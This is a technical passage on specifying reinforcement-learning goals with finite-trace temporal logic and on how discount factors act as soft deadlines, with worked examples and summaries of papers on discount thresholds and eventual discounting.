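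De Giacomo and colleagues also describe a test for whether a formula can safely be moved between finite and infinite runs. A formula passes if its truth value never changes when a finite run is extended with an endless "end" state in which every other proposition is false. F p and the response formula pass, but GF p fails because a finite run that ends at p satisfies it in LTLf, while the extended run never reaches p again. Of 18 common patterns for specifying business processes, 17 pass. They suggest that this may be why researchers so often blurred the distinction between finite and infinite runs.

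### Discounting as a soft deadline

Most learning algorithms put pressure on time in another way. They multiply a reward at step T by γᵀ, where the discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1. If arrival earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, a policy's score depends on both its speed and its probability of arrival. Consider a fast policy that arrives at step 10 half the time and otherwise never, and a slow policy that always arrives at step 100:

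| Discount factor γ | Fast policy, arrives half the time | Slow policy, always arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 |

With γ = 0.99, a learner would select the policy that fails half the time, because the slow policy scores higher only if γ is above about 0.9923.

The discounted score can be read as the probability of arriving before a random deadline. If each step carries a 1 per cent risk that time runs out, the chance of surviving T steps is 0.99ᵀ, which is also the discount applied to an arrival at step T. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) derives this for controlled random systems. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (2017) uses the same idea in a logic whose temporal operators, including "eventually", expire at random. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning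 Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) defines the expiry probability for "eventually" as an independent chance of expiring at every step. Unlike a fixed k, this deadline treats arrivals at steps 100 and 101 almost equally, but a policy that sometimes fails can outscore one that always arrives if it is fast enough when it succeeds.

How much it distorts the ranking depends on when episodes end. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, trained several agents at once on LTLf goals, with a reward at the end of each episode. They prove that if every episode lasts exactly H steps, the score is γᴴ times the probability of success, so discounting doesn't change which policy is best. With 100-step episodes, the two policies in the table would score 0.18 and 0.37 at γ = 0.99. If episodes stop on arrival, the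 score can fall below the true probability, but by at most ξ if

γ ≥ (1 − ξ)^(1/H)

To keep the error at or below 0.05, γ must be at least about 0.9995 for episodes of up to 100 steps and 0.99995 for episodes of up to 1,000. Adalat and colleagues note that one can also set γ to 1, since the episodes are finite.

In a deterministic closed loop, speed cannot compensate for failure in this way. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the discounted value is γᴺ if the policy arrives safely at step N and 0 if it never does, so a positive value proves arrival. That value can be tiny even when arrival is certain. The pole that starts at 2⁻¹⁰⁷⁴ is certain to fall, but its value is only about 0.00002 with γ = 0.99. In real arithmetic, the values for different starting positions of the pole come arbitrarily close to 0. The values for a set of starts all stay above some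 positive number exactly when every start in the set arrives by a common deadline.

Removing the discount can cause the opposite problem. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) considers a system with two states, 0 and 1, in which the policy chooses the next state freely and must eventually reach state 1. In state 0, staying has the same value as moving, because the policy can still move later. A policy that always picks an action with the highest value may therefore stay in state 0 forever. Choosing the optimal policy that reaches state 1 fastest prevents this.

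A discount factor close enough to 1 can favor both reaching the goal and reaching it quickly. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a finite set of policies and a finite horizon, there is a threshold below 1 above which the policy with the best discounted score has the highest probability of success and, among policies with that probability, the shortest successful runs. The paper applies this to language models that solve mathematics problems, counting each token of reasoning as a step. Discounting made the answers substantially shorter without reducing accuracy. But the threshold depends on the task and the available policies, so a developer cannot look up a safe discount factor.

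For goals that a policy must reach again and again, even a discount factor γ very close to 1 can favour the wrong policy. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) gives an example in which a safe action leads to a goal visit every second step for ever. A risky action leads to a visit at every step with probability α, and otherwise to permanent failure. With α = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, the safe action scores about 50 and the risky one 90. Moving γ towards 1 increases the preference for risk. By the paper's formula, a γ below about 0.11 would favour the safe action here, although Voloshin and colleagues conclude that no ordinary discount factor avoids the problem.

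Their remedy, eventual discounting, applies the discount only at visits to the goal. The safe action then scores 100 and the risky one still scores 90. This method removes the deadline, so for plain F goal, a policy that arrives at step 10 scores the same as one that arrives at step ten million.
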